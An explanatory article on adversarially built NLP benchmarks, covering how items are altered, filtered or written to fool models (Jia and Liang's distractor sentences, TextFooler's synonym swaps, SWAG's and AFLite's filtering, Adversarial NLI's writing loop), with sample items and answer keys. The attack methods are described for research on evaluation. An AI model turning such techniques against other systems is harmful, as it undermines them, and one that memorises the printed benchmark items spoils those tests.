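# Adversarially constructed NLP benchmarks and the biases of their creators

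## What it means to build a benchmark against a model

A benchmark is a set of questions, with a rule for scoring the answers, that researchers use to compare language models (programs that process and produce text). For most of the history of natural language processing (NLP), builders of benchmarks collected questions, gave the same ones to every model and counted the correct answers. From about 2017, a growing number of builders picked a model first, then selected, altered or wrote questions so that the model got them wrong. Researchers call such benchmarks adversarial, and the model that the builders set out to defeat is the adversary model.

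Builders like the method because it produces a hard test quickly. Critics object that the test depends on which model the builders chose to beat, whom they hired to write it, what they told the writers, and which answers they counted as correct. A model's score may partly reflect those decisions as well as the model itself.

### Items, answer keys and scores

A benchmark consists of items, each of which is a question together with its answer key, the answer that the benchmark counts as correct (many papers say "gold label"). In natural language inference, or NLI, the question is whether one sentence, the premise, makes a second sentence, the hypothesis, true, makes it false, or leaves it open. For example, the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" comes with three hypotheses, which makes three items.

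| Hypothesis | Answer key |
|---|---|
| There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Entailment (the premise makes it true) |
| A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Neutral (the premise leaves it open) |
| A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Contradiction (the premise makes it false) |

These items come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, read photo captions without seeing the photos. For each caption, they wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The corpus contains about 570,000 pairs of captions and sentences. Four more workers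 labeled each pair in a tenth of the corpus, and a label became the answer key if at least three of the five people, including the writer, chose it.

Annotator agreement is the share of independent human labellers who give an item the same answer. All five labellers agreed on 58% of the checked pairs, and about 2% of the pairs had no majority. The remaining pairs had a majority but not full agreement. In one of these, the premise describes a smiling woman in costume holding an umbrella, and the hypothesis describes a happy woman in a fairy costume holding an umbrella. Three labellers chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. The correct answer is recorded as neutral, and a model that answers "entailment" loses as much credit as it would on a pair on which all five agreed.

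A reading comprehension item consists of a passage, a question and an answer taken from the passage. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) uses a Wikipedia paragraph about the Super Bowl, which mentions that John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" and the correct answer is "John Elway".

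For NLI the usual score is accuracy, the share of items on which the model's answer matches the key. Reading comprehension often uses the F1 score, which gives credit for overlapping words. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that appear in the key and the share of the key's words that appear in the model's answer. If the key is "John Elway", the answer "Quarterback John Elway" gets 2/3 on the first and 1 on the second, for an F1 of 0.8.

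Some benchmarks also ask for a confidence level with each answer. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration error measures the gap between the two. A model that gives 90% confidence on every item but gets only 10% right is off by 80 percentage points.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high and so close together that researchers can no longer use it to rank them. The standard historical example is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of nine English tasks released in 2018. Its creators thought the methods of the day could not solve it (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021, *Dynabench*). By July 2019 the leading system scored 88.4, above the estimated 87.1 for non-expert people (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019,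 *SuperGLUE*).

To build SuperGLUE, GLUE's replacement, Wang and colleagues kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and put out a public call for others, which drew about 30 proposals. They ran BERT, a leading language model of the time, on the candidates that met their other criteria and dropped those it already did too well on. SuperGLUE was therefore also built against a model, but by selecting whole tasks instead of single items. It did not last long either. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, judged all eight of its tasks effectively saturated.

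The more recent case is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, because models were scoring above 90% on MMLU. Scores that high leave little room for improvement, and even a model that knew every subject perfectly would lose some points, since Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that 6.49% of the questions contain errors. Developers have partly moved away from MMLU. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 come with no MMLU score, but warns that a developer may also leave a benchmark out for reasons of cost or positioning. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam are rising too, with frontier models gaining 30 percentage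 points in a single year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. It measures saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, then computing exp(−R²), an index that approaches 1 as the top scores get closer together. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 90% on a test of 10,000 items. The formula replaces the number of items with its square root, here 100, to keep very large tests from looking artificially unsaturated. The standard error is then about 4 points, R is about 0.5 and the index is 0.78, which falls in the paper's "high" class.

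That count depends heavily on the square root. If the formula used all 10,000 items, the same two-point gap would be about five standard errors wide and the index would be practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change across their 60 benchmarks, the ranking from least to most saturated barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

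### Why builders turned to items that models fail

The builders of a saturated test can keep the next set of questions secret, though Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks (only four of their 60 were private, so this is weak evidence). They can make the test larger, but Bowman and Dahl point out that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many items as detecting one from 80% to 81%, although both steps remove a twentieth of the errors. They can also try to get more information from the old test. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a judge model compared how other models had worked through items that they all got right. Those comparisons predicted performance on harder items with about a fifth of the error of a baseline that had only the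 saturated scores, but they did not beat that baseline in several earlier periods.

Or they can make the test harder, most surely by collecting items that current models get wrong. Bowman and Dahl, who criticize this approach, acknowledge that it guarantees a supply of data that challenges current systems, at least in the short term.

A second motive was concern about whether the high scores were real. In the bamboo sticks example, the contradiction contains the word "not", and the neutral hypothesis adds a purpose ("to help provide for her family"). If writers do this often enough, a model can learn that "not" signals contradiction and label items without using the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, called such patterns annotation artefacts. They arise from how people write the items, and they give away the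 answer without requiring the intended skill. A simple classifier given only the hypothesis labelled about 67% of SNLI correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. Mishra, Arunkumar and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Parameters Associated with the Quality of Benchmarks in NLP*, list 68 measurable properties of a dataset, from sentence length to repeated opening words, that may indicate such patterns or help remove them. An adversary model that has learned the artefacts will get the giveaway items right, so a builder who keeps only the items it gets wrong should be left with fewer giveaways.

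### Three ways of building

Benchmark builders can alter existing items. Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of a paragraph about the Super Bowl. The question and its correct answer stayed the same, but a model that had answered "John Elway" now answered "Jeff Dean".

In adversarial filtering, benchmark builders run an adversary model on a pool of items and remove the ones that are easy for it.

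One way to build a benchmark against a model is model-in-the-loop writing, in which people write new items and see after each attempt whether the model got it right.

Usage varies, and Bowman and Dahl also use "adversarial filtering" for writing items against a model. Filtering and most writing of this kind share a failure screen, a rule that admits an item only if one or more adversary models get it wrong. Phan and colleagues also used one for Humanity's Last Exam, rejecting any submitted question that the models they tested it on could answer.

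### Where the creators' choices enter

Creators make decisions at six points: the task definition, the instructions, the writers, the adversary model, the rule for acceptance and the answer key.

The task definition settles, in principle, which answers are right. Bowman and colleagues discuss a premise that reports a boat sinking in the Pacific and a hypothesis that reports one sinking in the Atlantic. If both sentences describe one event, they contradict each other; if they may describe two, the label is neutral. Both conventions can give odd results. Under the one-event rule, for example, a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradicts a sentence about having a sandwich for lunch. SNLI ties both sentences to one photographed scene, which makes the one-event reading natural. The third bamboo-stick item depends on that reading, since otherwise the woman who takes no money could be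 somebody else. A model that answers "neutral" there may understand English well but not apply the convention. Creators also decide how broad an ability a task is taken to represent. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) points out that the creators of GLUE and SuperGLUE presented them as evaluations of "general-purpose" language understanding, although GLUE contained only tasks on single English sentences and pairs of sentences.

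Instructions shape what writers produce, sometimes through a single example. In the SNLI instructions, workers saw a caption about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as a true sentence and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as a possible one. Gururangan and colleagues found that "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of entailed hypotheses, and that purpose clauses were typical of neutral ones. They think the example probably primed the writers. Their evidence is that the data resemble the example, but photographs taken outdoors would also make words like "outdoors" more common.

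Crowdworkers and experts bring different habits to writing a benchmark. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers adopt shortcuts to produce sentences quickly. Bowman and Dahl think experts may steer a dataset toward the phenomena their field already studies.

The choice of adversary model determines which errors the test collects. Bowman and Dahl warn that filtering items against a model can remove coverage of whole skills the task requires, just because the model has already mastered them. To address a related concern, Kiela and colleagues used two models with different architectures in one round of item writing, so that the items would not fit the quirks of a single model.

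Benchmarks differ a good deal in what they require of an item beyond the model's failure. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had other people check each item that the model got wrong. Two checkers had to agree with the writer, and a third broke ties. For Humanity's Last Exam, graduate-level reviewers assessed the questions first, and then organisers and experts did.

Finally, someone has to set the answer key, whether by majority vote, expert judgment or copying from a textbook, and copying can introduce errors too. Gema and colleagues traced some of MMLU's errors to faulty extraction from the original source, and in one logic question the key lists a formula as correct but the same formula with fewer brackets as wrong.

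### What a low score can mean

A low score on an ordinary sample of items suggests that the model lacks the skill. When items are selected because models fail them, that selection could also explain the low score. Bowman and Dahl note in a footnote that any imperfect model would look hopeless on a benchmark made up entirely of its own errors. For example, the version of BERT that Nie and colleagues used scored 91.3% on SNLI, but with no change in ability it would score zero on a benchmark made up of the roughly 850 test items it missed.

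In the first round of Adversarial NLI, writers tried to fool a BERT model, and the test set kept only the model's verified errors. The model therefore scored 0.0% on it, "by design", as Nie and colleagues say. Random guessing would have scored about 33%, so the zero reflects only how the examples were selected.

BERT's results on the later rounds are more informative because nobody selected those items for BERT's own errors. The adversaries were versions of RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same family. BERT still scored only 29% on each round, which is below chance. That looks like a real weakness, but two models so similar in design probably share many mistakes, and some of the selection effect would then carry over to BERT.

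The same effect shows up in people. Jia and Liang's main procedure prepared up to five altered versions of an item and kept the one that produced the worst answer. Human F1 fell from 92.6 on the original items to 79.5 on these, but Jia and Liang attribute much of this drop to ordinary slips rather than to the added sentences misleading readers. If a group of readers errs on 5% of items, the chance that at least one of five such groups errs on a given item is about 23%, even when all five see the same text. When they added one approved sentence at random, without looking for the worst case, human F1 was 89.2. Selecting worst cases cannot explain the drop on these randomly altered items for the four models they studied most closely, which scored between 71 and 80 on the originals and between 39 and 47 on the altered versions.

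## Programs that alter or filter items

### Adding a sentence

Jia and Liang made the distracting sentences they added to Wikipedia paragraphs from the questions. Their program first changed a question's meaning by swapping nouns and adjectives for antonyms, and names and numbers for words with similar uses. In "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", "ABC" became "NBC" and "domestic" became "foreign". Jia and Liang had written one fake answer for each of 26 answer types, and the program chose "Central Park" because it matched the type of the real answer. About 50 hand-written grammar rules then combined the altered question and the fake answer into "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Finally, five crowdworkers each corrected the sentence, and three others threw out any version that was ungrammatical or contradicted the correct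 answer.

The paragraphs came from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which has about 108,000 questions. On 1,000 of its items, the average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when the program picked the most damaging approved sentence for each model. The most robust model scored 46.6. The four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely took 96.6% of their wrong answers from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% for people.

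The method works only if the added sentence doesn't change the correct answer. Jia and Liang read 100 altered items that one model had failed and found one exception, in which the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic" and the added sentence could be read as answering the question.

Models can also easily learn a program's fixed rules for altering items. Jia and Liang retrained one model on items with added sentences, and its F1 on the altered test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and changed the list of fake answers, replacing "Jeff Dean" with "Charles Babbage" as the fake person. The retrained model scored 39.2, barely better than before retraining. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

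In another version, the program searched for any ten words that would mislead a model, without regard to grammar. The resulting gibberish cut the average F1 of the four main models to 6.7. But it mostly exploited quirks of the model it was tuned against, so it worked much less well on others. Gibberish tuned against one model cut that model's F1 to 2.7, while two models of a different design still scored 48.8 and 51.1. Grammatical sentences chosen against the same model exploited a weakness that the models shared, and brought those two down to 32.7 and 34.2.

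### Replacing words

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which changes words in the text instead of adding to it. It needs access only to the model's answers and confidence scores.

The program first ranks the words by importance, deleting each in turn. If a model is 90% confident that a film review is positive, but only 60% confident without "superb", the importance of "superb" is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. If deleting a word flips the model's answer, the program also adds the rise in confidence in the new answer. A deletion that lowers confidence in "positive" from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises confidence in "negative" from 0.1 to 0.7 scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

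Starting with the most important word and skipping words such as "the" and "when", the program then does the following:

1. It collects up to 50 of the word's nearest synonyms, judged by the similarity of their word vectors (lists of numbers that represent how words are used).
2. It keeps the synonyms that are the same part of speech.
3. It puts each one into the sentence and uses a separate neural network to compare the new sentence with the old. Synonyms that change the sentence too much drop out.
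4. If any remaining synonym makes the model change its answer, the program uses the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original, and stops. If none does, it uses the one that lowers the model's confidence most and goes on to the next word.

BERT's accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0% on SNLI and from 86.0% to 11.5% on short movie reviews after changes to fewer than a fifth of the words.

Altered items keep their original answers, on the assumption that a sentence with similar words and a similar vector has the same correct answer. Changing a single word can break that assumption. Jin and colleagues give the example of a premise about a kid running in a red hat. The hypothesis "a kid is running" follows from it, but "a girl is running" does not, since the kid may be a boy. They asked people to label 100 altered items from each of two datasets, along with the originals. The labels for the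 two versions matched for 92% of the movie reviews and 85% of the SNLI items. Some of the mismatches may be ordinary disagreement, which is common on SNLI even with unaltered text. Even if the edit had changed the correct answer in all the mismatched SNLI items (15%), and BERT had been right each time, its accuracy would be only about 19%, so on these figures most of the drop is real.

### What people make of the altered items

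Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran a larger check, *Adversarial GLUE*, and reported worse results. They applied 14 methods of alteration, including TextFooler, to five of the GLUE tasks. They discarded about 90% of the automatically produced items, and they say in the abstract that around 90% of such items change the meaning or mislead people. Their breakdown does not support a figure that high, because programs rejected most of the items before anyone read them.

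The first check kept an item only if it fooled all three adversary models (BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models). Another check dropped items with more than 15% of their words changed. Together, the automatic checks removed 60–80% of the items. Five crowdworkers then labelled each remaining item. About 30–40% of these items failed because fewer than four of the five workers agreed, and another 20–30% because the workers agreed on an answer that differed from the original key. Out of 100 altered items, the automatic checks might remove 70 and the crowdworkers' labels about 18 more, leaving 12.

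When people read the altered items, they judged that the edit had changed the answer in roughly a quarter of cases, and they could not agree in another third. This is much worse than what Jin and colleagues found. But the standard was stricter, since four of five workers had to agree, and every item had already fooled three models, which may favor edits that really change the answer.

Agreement among labellers also depends on the kind of edit. Wang and colleagues measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. On MultiNLI, an NLI dataset that covers several genres, kappa before any filtering was 0.24 for TextFooler's synonyms and 0.53 for a program that inserts typos. Readers can usually still recognize a misspelled word, but a near-synonym can change what the sentence claims.

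The finished benchmark, AdvGLUE, was very hard for the models of 2021. ELECTRA, which played no part in selecting the items, averaged 93.2 on GLUE and 41.7 on AdvGLUE. The best model tested scored 60.9 on AdvGLUE. Some of the drop from GLUE to AdvGLUE comes from the requirement that generated items fool three models, as happens whenever items are selected because models fail on them. About a fifth of the test items did not go through the human check. A program had added web addresses or phrases such as "and true is true" to these items, and Wang and colleagues considered them valid by definition.

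Even a valid edit can introduce a new artefact. *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction* describes a program that puts NLI hypotheses into the passive and then swaps the two nouns, which changes the correct answer from entailment to contradiction. For example, a hypothesis about a woman using an umbrella becomes "A woman is being used by a large umbrella". Three NLI models got between 1% and 5.4% of these items right. After training on similar items, two of the three got over 98%. But a classifier given only the hypothesis got 96%, because an absurd sentence is nearly always a contradiction. Swapping the names of two people instead produces nothing absurd. On those items, the hypothesis-only classifier got 16% and the two retrained models got 62% and 75%.

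### Generating wrong answers and replacing the easy ones

Filtering selects which items, or which wrong answers, stay in the benchmark without changing their text. The method first appeared in *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. Each question gives one caption and the first words of the next, such as "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She". The correct ending is the rest of the real caption. A language model wrote 1,023 wrong endings for each question.

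Machine-written endings may differ from human ones in length or word choice, so a model could find the right answer without understanding the situation described. To prevent this, the program started with a few wrong endings for each question and replaced the easy ones in rounds. Each round, it trained an adversary on a random 80% of the questions to tell real endings from generated ones, then ran it on the other 20%. A wrong ending counted as easy if the adversary scored it below the real one. The program replaced up to two easy endings per question with unused ones that the adversary scored higher, then drew a new split and trained again. The adversary's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance.

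The adversary combined four small models that used only stylistic features, such as sentence length, word choice and how predictable the text was. Zellers and colleagues reasoned that style should not reveal what happens next, so any success these models had must come from artefacts. This assumption is fairly safe, but it does not cover artefacts that the four models could not detect.

Crowdworkers then saw the real ending among five generated ones. They ranked the real one first 53.5% of the time and second 20.2% of the time. In the remaining cases, the builders dropped the item or replaced some of its wrong endings. On the finished set, the majority vote of five people was right 88% of the time, and the best model was right 59% of the time.

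BERT soon scored over 86%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why by withholding parts of the input. Without the caption, BERT still scored 74.8%. When the words of each ending were also shuffled, it scored 60.4%, more than the best earlier model had scored with the full text. The style filter had removed the patterns that its four small models could use but left others that BERT could use.

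Solving the problem took a better text generator as well as a stronger adversary. When the HellaSwag team reran the filter with BERT as the adversary on endings from SWAG's language model, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, because too few of those endings could pass for human writing. With endings from GPT, a newer language model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%. HellaSwag therefore uses GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them, and it adds how-to articles from WikiHow to the video captions.

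HellaSwag's stronger filter also produced bad items. People at first chose the official answer to the video questions only 60% of the time, because some of the generated endings were plausible. Over several rounds, workers marked wrong endings that seemed realistic, and the builders replaced them. The builders then kept the 25,000 video questions and 45,000 WikiHow questions on which workers were most likely to choose the official answer. People scored 95.6% on the final dataset, and BERT scored 47.3%. Both scores partly reflect selection, since the builders chose wrong endings that were hard for BERT and questions that were easy for people. Other researchers have since audited the validity of the items.

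### AFLite

SWAG's method works only if a program can generate many wrong answers, and it requires retraining the adversary in every round. AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) works on items that people have already written and uses a large neural network only once. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) developed it for *WinoGrande*, a large set of questions modelled on the Winograd Schema Challenge.

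A Winograd schema is a pair of nearly identical sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" is the trophy. If the last word is "small", "it" is the suitcase. Crowdworkers wrote about 77,000 such sentences in pairs, and other workers approved 53,000 of them. AFLite then ran as follows:

1. **Representations.** The builders trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of the items and discarded those items. They used this model once to turn each of the other 47,000 into a vector.
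2. **Random partitions and weak classifiers.** The program picked 10,000 items at random and trained a logistic regression on their vectors. This is a simple classifier that adds up weighted features and can draw only a straight boundary between the two answers. The program recorded its predictions for all the items it had not trained on, and did this 64 times with different random picks.
3. **Predictability score.** An item's score was the share of these predictions that were correct. Classifiers that had trained on the item did not count.
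4. **Threshold.** The program removed the items with the highest scores, up to 500 in a round, provided that they scored at least 0.75.
5. **Stopping rule.** It went back to step 2 with the remaining items and new classifiers. It stopped when a round removed fewer than 500 items or when no more than 10,000 were left.

This left 12,282 items.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, explain why the procedure should work. They define the bias of a set S as the accuracy that classifiers can be expected to reach on items of S held out from training. If all held-out groups of a given size are equally likely, that equals the average predictability of the items:

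R(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ s(i)

Here |S| is the number of items and s(i) is the probability that a classifier trained without item i predicts it correctly. The ideal filter would find the subset of a given minimum size with the lowest R, but there are far too many subsets to try. AFLite instead removes the items that add most to the average. Each removal changes what the next classifiers learn, so the result may not be the best subset.

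### One round on ten items

The table shows a small example with five pairs of sentences. The first four pairs are shortened from WinoGrande and the last is the trophy pair, but the counts are invented. Each of ten classifiers trains on six items and predicts the other four, making 40 predictions in all. The threshold is 0.75, and a round can remove at most two items.

| | Item | Answer | Predictions | Correct | Score |
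|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A monkey loves the balls and ignores the blocks because he finds them exciting | balls | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 2 | The same, but dull | blocks | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 3 | William climbs easy walls and Jason hard ones because he is weak | William | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4 | The same, but strong | Jason | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 5 | Robert gets up at nine and Samuel at six, so he has less time | Robert | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
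| 6 | The same, but more time | Samuel | 5 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 7 | A bottle and a toy fall, and it calms the hungry baby | bottle | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 8 | The same, but the baby is full | toy | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 9 | The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large | trophy | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 10 | The same, but too small | suitcase | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |

Items 1, 2 and 3 reach the threshold. The program removes items 1 and 3, which have the highest scores, and keeps item 2 because the round has reached its limit. The classifiers were right on 24 of 40 predictions, or 60%. For the eight remaining items, they were right on 15 of 31, or 48%, so the set is already harder.

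The program now trains new classifiers on random groups of six from the eight remaining items and computes new scores. Suppose only item 2 reaches 0.75 this time. The program removes it, then stops because it removed fewer than two items in this round. Seven items are left, including item 4 but not its partner.

Losing partners matters because the pairs protect against artefacts. A model that always links "trophy" with "doesn't fit" scores 50% on a pair of trophy sentences, getting one right and the other wrong. If the test includes only one of the two, the same model could score 100% or 0%. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the filtered items have no partner. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half and adds that many of the filtered sentences are not true Winograd schemas.

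### Does an easy item contain an artefact?

AFLite removes items that are easy to predict. According to *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), the rationale is that any item a shallow linear model can classify correctly must contain artefacts. But an item may also be easy because the skill it tests is easy.

Artefacts can be hard to tell apart from common sense, as WinoGrande's two sentences about a monkey show. AFLite flagged both, and Sakaguchi and colleagues explain that the answers follow from matching positive words with positive and negative with negative, since the monkey loves what is exciting and ignores what is dull. They count this as an artefact, but knowing that animals and people like exciting things is also common sense, which the benchmark is supposed to test.

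Le Bras and colleagues tested the assumption on artificial data, having added artefacts to known items. After filtering, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 50.7%, while that of a more flexible classifier, which could learn the real pattern, fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. AFLite worked as intended, but in this test a linear classifier could succeed only by using the artefacts. In real language, a simple classifier on RoBERTa's vectors may also pick up legitimate clues, because those vectors already encode much of the sentence's meaning.

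The evidence from SNLI is mixed. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6% after filtering. The smaller training set explains little of this drop, since RoBERTa scored 88.3% with a random training set of the same size. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so the filter had removed items that were easier for people as well. One was a sound but easy item with the premise "A man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand" and the hypothesis "A man smiles". The filter kept an item whose premise describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium and whose hypothesis is "A man giving a speech". That item is labeled neutral, but many readers would choose entailment. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove genuinely easy items.

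Training results give the best evidence that many of the removed items taught shortcuts. Le Bras and colleagues trained one RoBERTa model on all 550,000 SNLI items and another on 182,000 filtered ones, then tested both on HANS, a set of NLI items designed to catch models that rely on overlapping words and phrases. The second model, with a third of the data, scored higher on all three parts of HANS (94% against 88%, 46% against 28%, and 39% against 22%), though the last pair of scores varied a lot between training runs. The two models scored about the same on most of the other tests.

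The difficulty of the filtered set also depends on which model's vectors the program uses. When the program used vectors from an older, weaker model, RoBERTa scored 78.9% on the remaining SNLI items instead of 62.6%. Other researchers have since used 18 different adversary models to run AFLite on evaluation sets.

### Where models stand now

People scored 94.0% on WinoGrande when it came out, and RoBERTa scored 79.1% after training on about 41,000 items, most of which AFLite had removed from the filtered set. RoBERTa could score this high on a test filtered with its own vectors because the filter used only simple classifiers on fixed vectors, while the full model could adjust all its parameters to the task. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists later scores of 80.2% for Llama 2 70B, 83.7% for Gemma 2 27B and 87.5% for GPT-4, which was given only a few examples. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the best models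 of 2026 probably score higher.

BERT came within two points of the human score on SWAG only months after the benchmark's release. The low scores on adversarial SQuAD, HellaSwag and AdvGLUE are all from models from 2016 to 2021, so they don't show what current models can do.

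## Crowdworkers writing against a model

A model can learn a program's fixed rules, but people can think of a new trick when an old one stops working. They can also handle texts that are too hard for programs. When Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) tried a neural paraphrasing program on paragraph-long quiz questions in *Trick Me If You Can*, only 3% of its rewrites were valid.

### The writing loop

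Model-in-the-loop writing usually goes like this:

1. The builders show a writer a text and, in some projects, the answer that the item must have.
2. The writer composes an item.
3. The adversary model answers at once, and the writer sees the answer, sometimes along with the model's confidence.
4. If the model is right, the writer tries again, up to a limit.
5. If the model is wrong, other people check the item, because the mistake may be the writer's.

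In one item from Adversarial NLI, the premise is a short story about a man taking a survey, with the sentence "He gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing." The worker had to write something that was definitely incorrect, and wrote "He gave some of the information he felt comfortable sharing." This fooled the model, which answered "entailment", and two checkers agreed that the sentence contradicts the story. In formal logic, though, the model's answer is correct, since anyone who gives all of the information also gives some of it. Checkers catch a writer's mistakes, but they approve a debatable reading if they share it.

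### Quiz writers who saw the model's evidence

Wallace and colleagues recruited their writers from fans of Quizbowl, a contest for school and university teams. Someone reads out a paragraph of clues, hardest first, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. Clues that are hard for people can be easy for a computer. A question about *Madama Butterfly* opens with the aria "Un Bel Di", which is enough for a simple program to find the opera. The word "martensite" appears only in questions about steel, so a program can answer those from that word alone. People who write for human players can't easily notice such giveaways.

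The interface showed writers the model's top five guesses, the point in the question where it first got the answer right, and the words that most influenced its guesses. In one example, a writer begins a question about Brahms by saying that Karl Ferdinand Pohl showed the composer some pieces. The model answers correctly. The writer sees that Pohl's name is on Brahms's Wikipedia page and replaces it with "the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein", and the model now guesses Chopin. Later the phrase "Variations on a Theme" gives the answer away, so the writer translates the title into German.

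In this way, 115 people wrote 1,213 questions, with prizes for questions read out at live matches. They wrote 807 against a search engine that matched words in the question to stored text, and 406 against a small neural network. Writers who couldn't fool the model could still submit their questions, so the low scores that followed were not just a result of discarding questions the model got right.

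Wallace and colleagues expected the interface to expose artefacts that writers would otherwise miss, and some writers reported that it did. One had used a clue about Kraków becoming a free city in a question on the Congress of Vienna, and realized it was a stock clue only when the model recognized it. But some questions fooled models for reasons other than avoiding a giveaway. In a sample of 100 questions, 38% paraphrased familiar clues and 26% used clues found in neither Wikipedia nor earlier quiz questions. A model can fail on these new clues because it lacks the fact.

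The questions were not harder for people. Players answered 89.7% of a sample of 60 correctly, compared with 84.2% of 60 ordinary championship questions (a difference that could be chance), and they answered earlier. The accuracy of a neural network that the writers never saw fell from 54.1% on ordinary questions to 32.4% on those written against the search engine. In a live match, a team of strong players beat the best Quizbowl system of the time by 300 to 30, although it had beaten a comparable team by 475 to 200 on ordinary questions.

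The choice of adversary mattered a great deal, though. Questions written against the search engine were also hard for the neural models, but questions written against the neural network barely affected the search engine. Wallace and colleagues think this is partly because an unfamiliar clue could lead the network to a wrong answer, while the search engine mostly ignored it.

### Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues applied the loop on a much larger scale, with paid workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker received a passage and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis that was "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither. After each attempt, the worker saw the model's probability for each label. Workers who fooled the model also explained why they thought it had failed.

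| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | One BERT-Large model | Several RoBERTa models | Several RoBERTa models with more training data |
| Passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to guides |
| Hypotheses written | About 19,000 | About 47,000 | About 103,000 |
| Attempts allowed per passage and label | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Average attempts | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
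| Model disagreed with the writer | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Model disagreed and checkers backed the writer | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average time per confirmed error | 3 min 19 s | 5 min 55 s | 4 min 44 s |

The BERT model was trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. The RoBERTa models in round 2 were also trained on the items from round 1 and a set of fact-checking claims. Those in round 3 were trained on all of this plus the items from round 2. In rounds 2 and 3, the program picked one of the RoBERTa models at random for each attempt, so that workers wouldn't just exploit the quirks of a single model.

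The models became harder to fool. Round 3 changed both the passages and the model, so its overall error rate can't be compared directly with round 2's, but on Wikipedia passages alone, the rate of confirmed errors fell from 8.1% in round 2 to 6.9% in round 3.

The last two percentages in each column also show how much the checking mattered. In rounds 2 and 3, the checkers agreed with the writer's answer in only about half of the cases where the model had apparently been fooled. Without this step, the unconfirmed cases would also have counted as model errors.

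Pay rose as the rounds got harder, and workers earned a bonus for each hypothesis that fooled the model and passed the check. According to Kiela and colleagues, an item cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with about $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI. The development and test sets, 3,200 items each, contain only confirmed model errors. The training set of about 163,000 items also includes attempts that failed to fool the model, which nobody checked.

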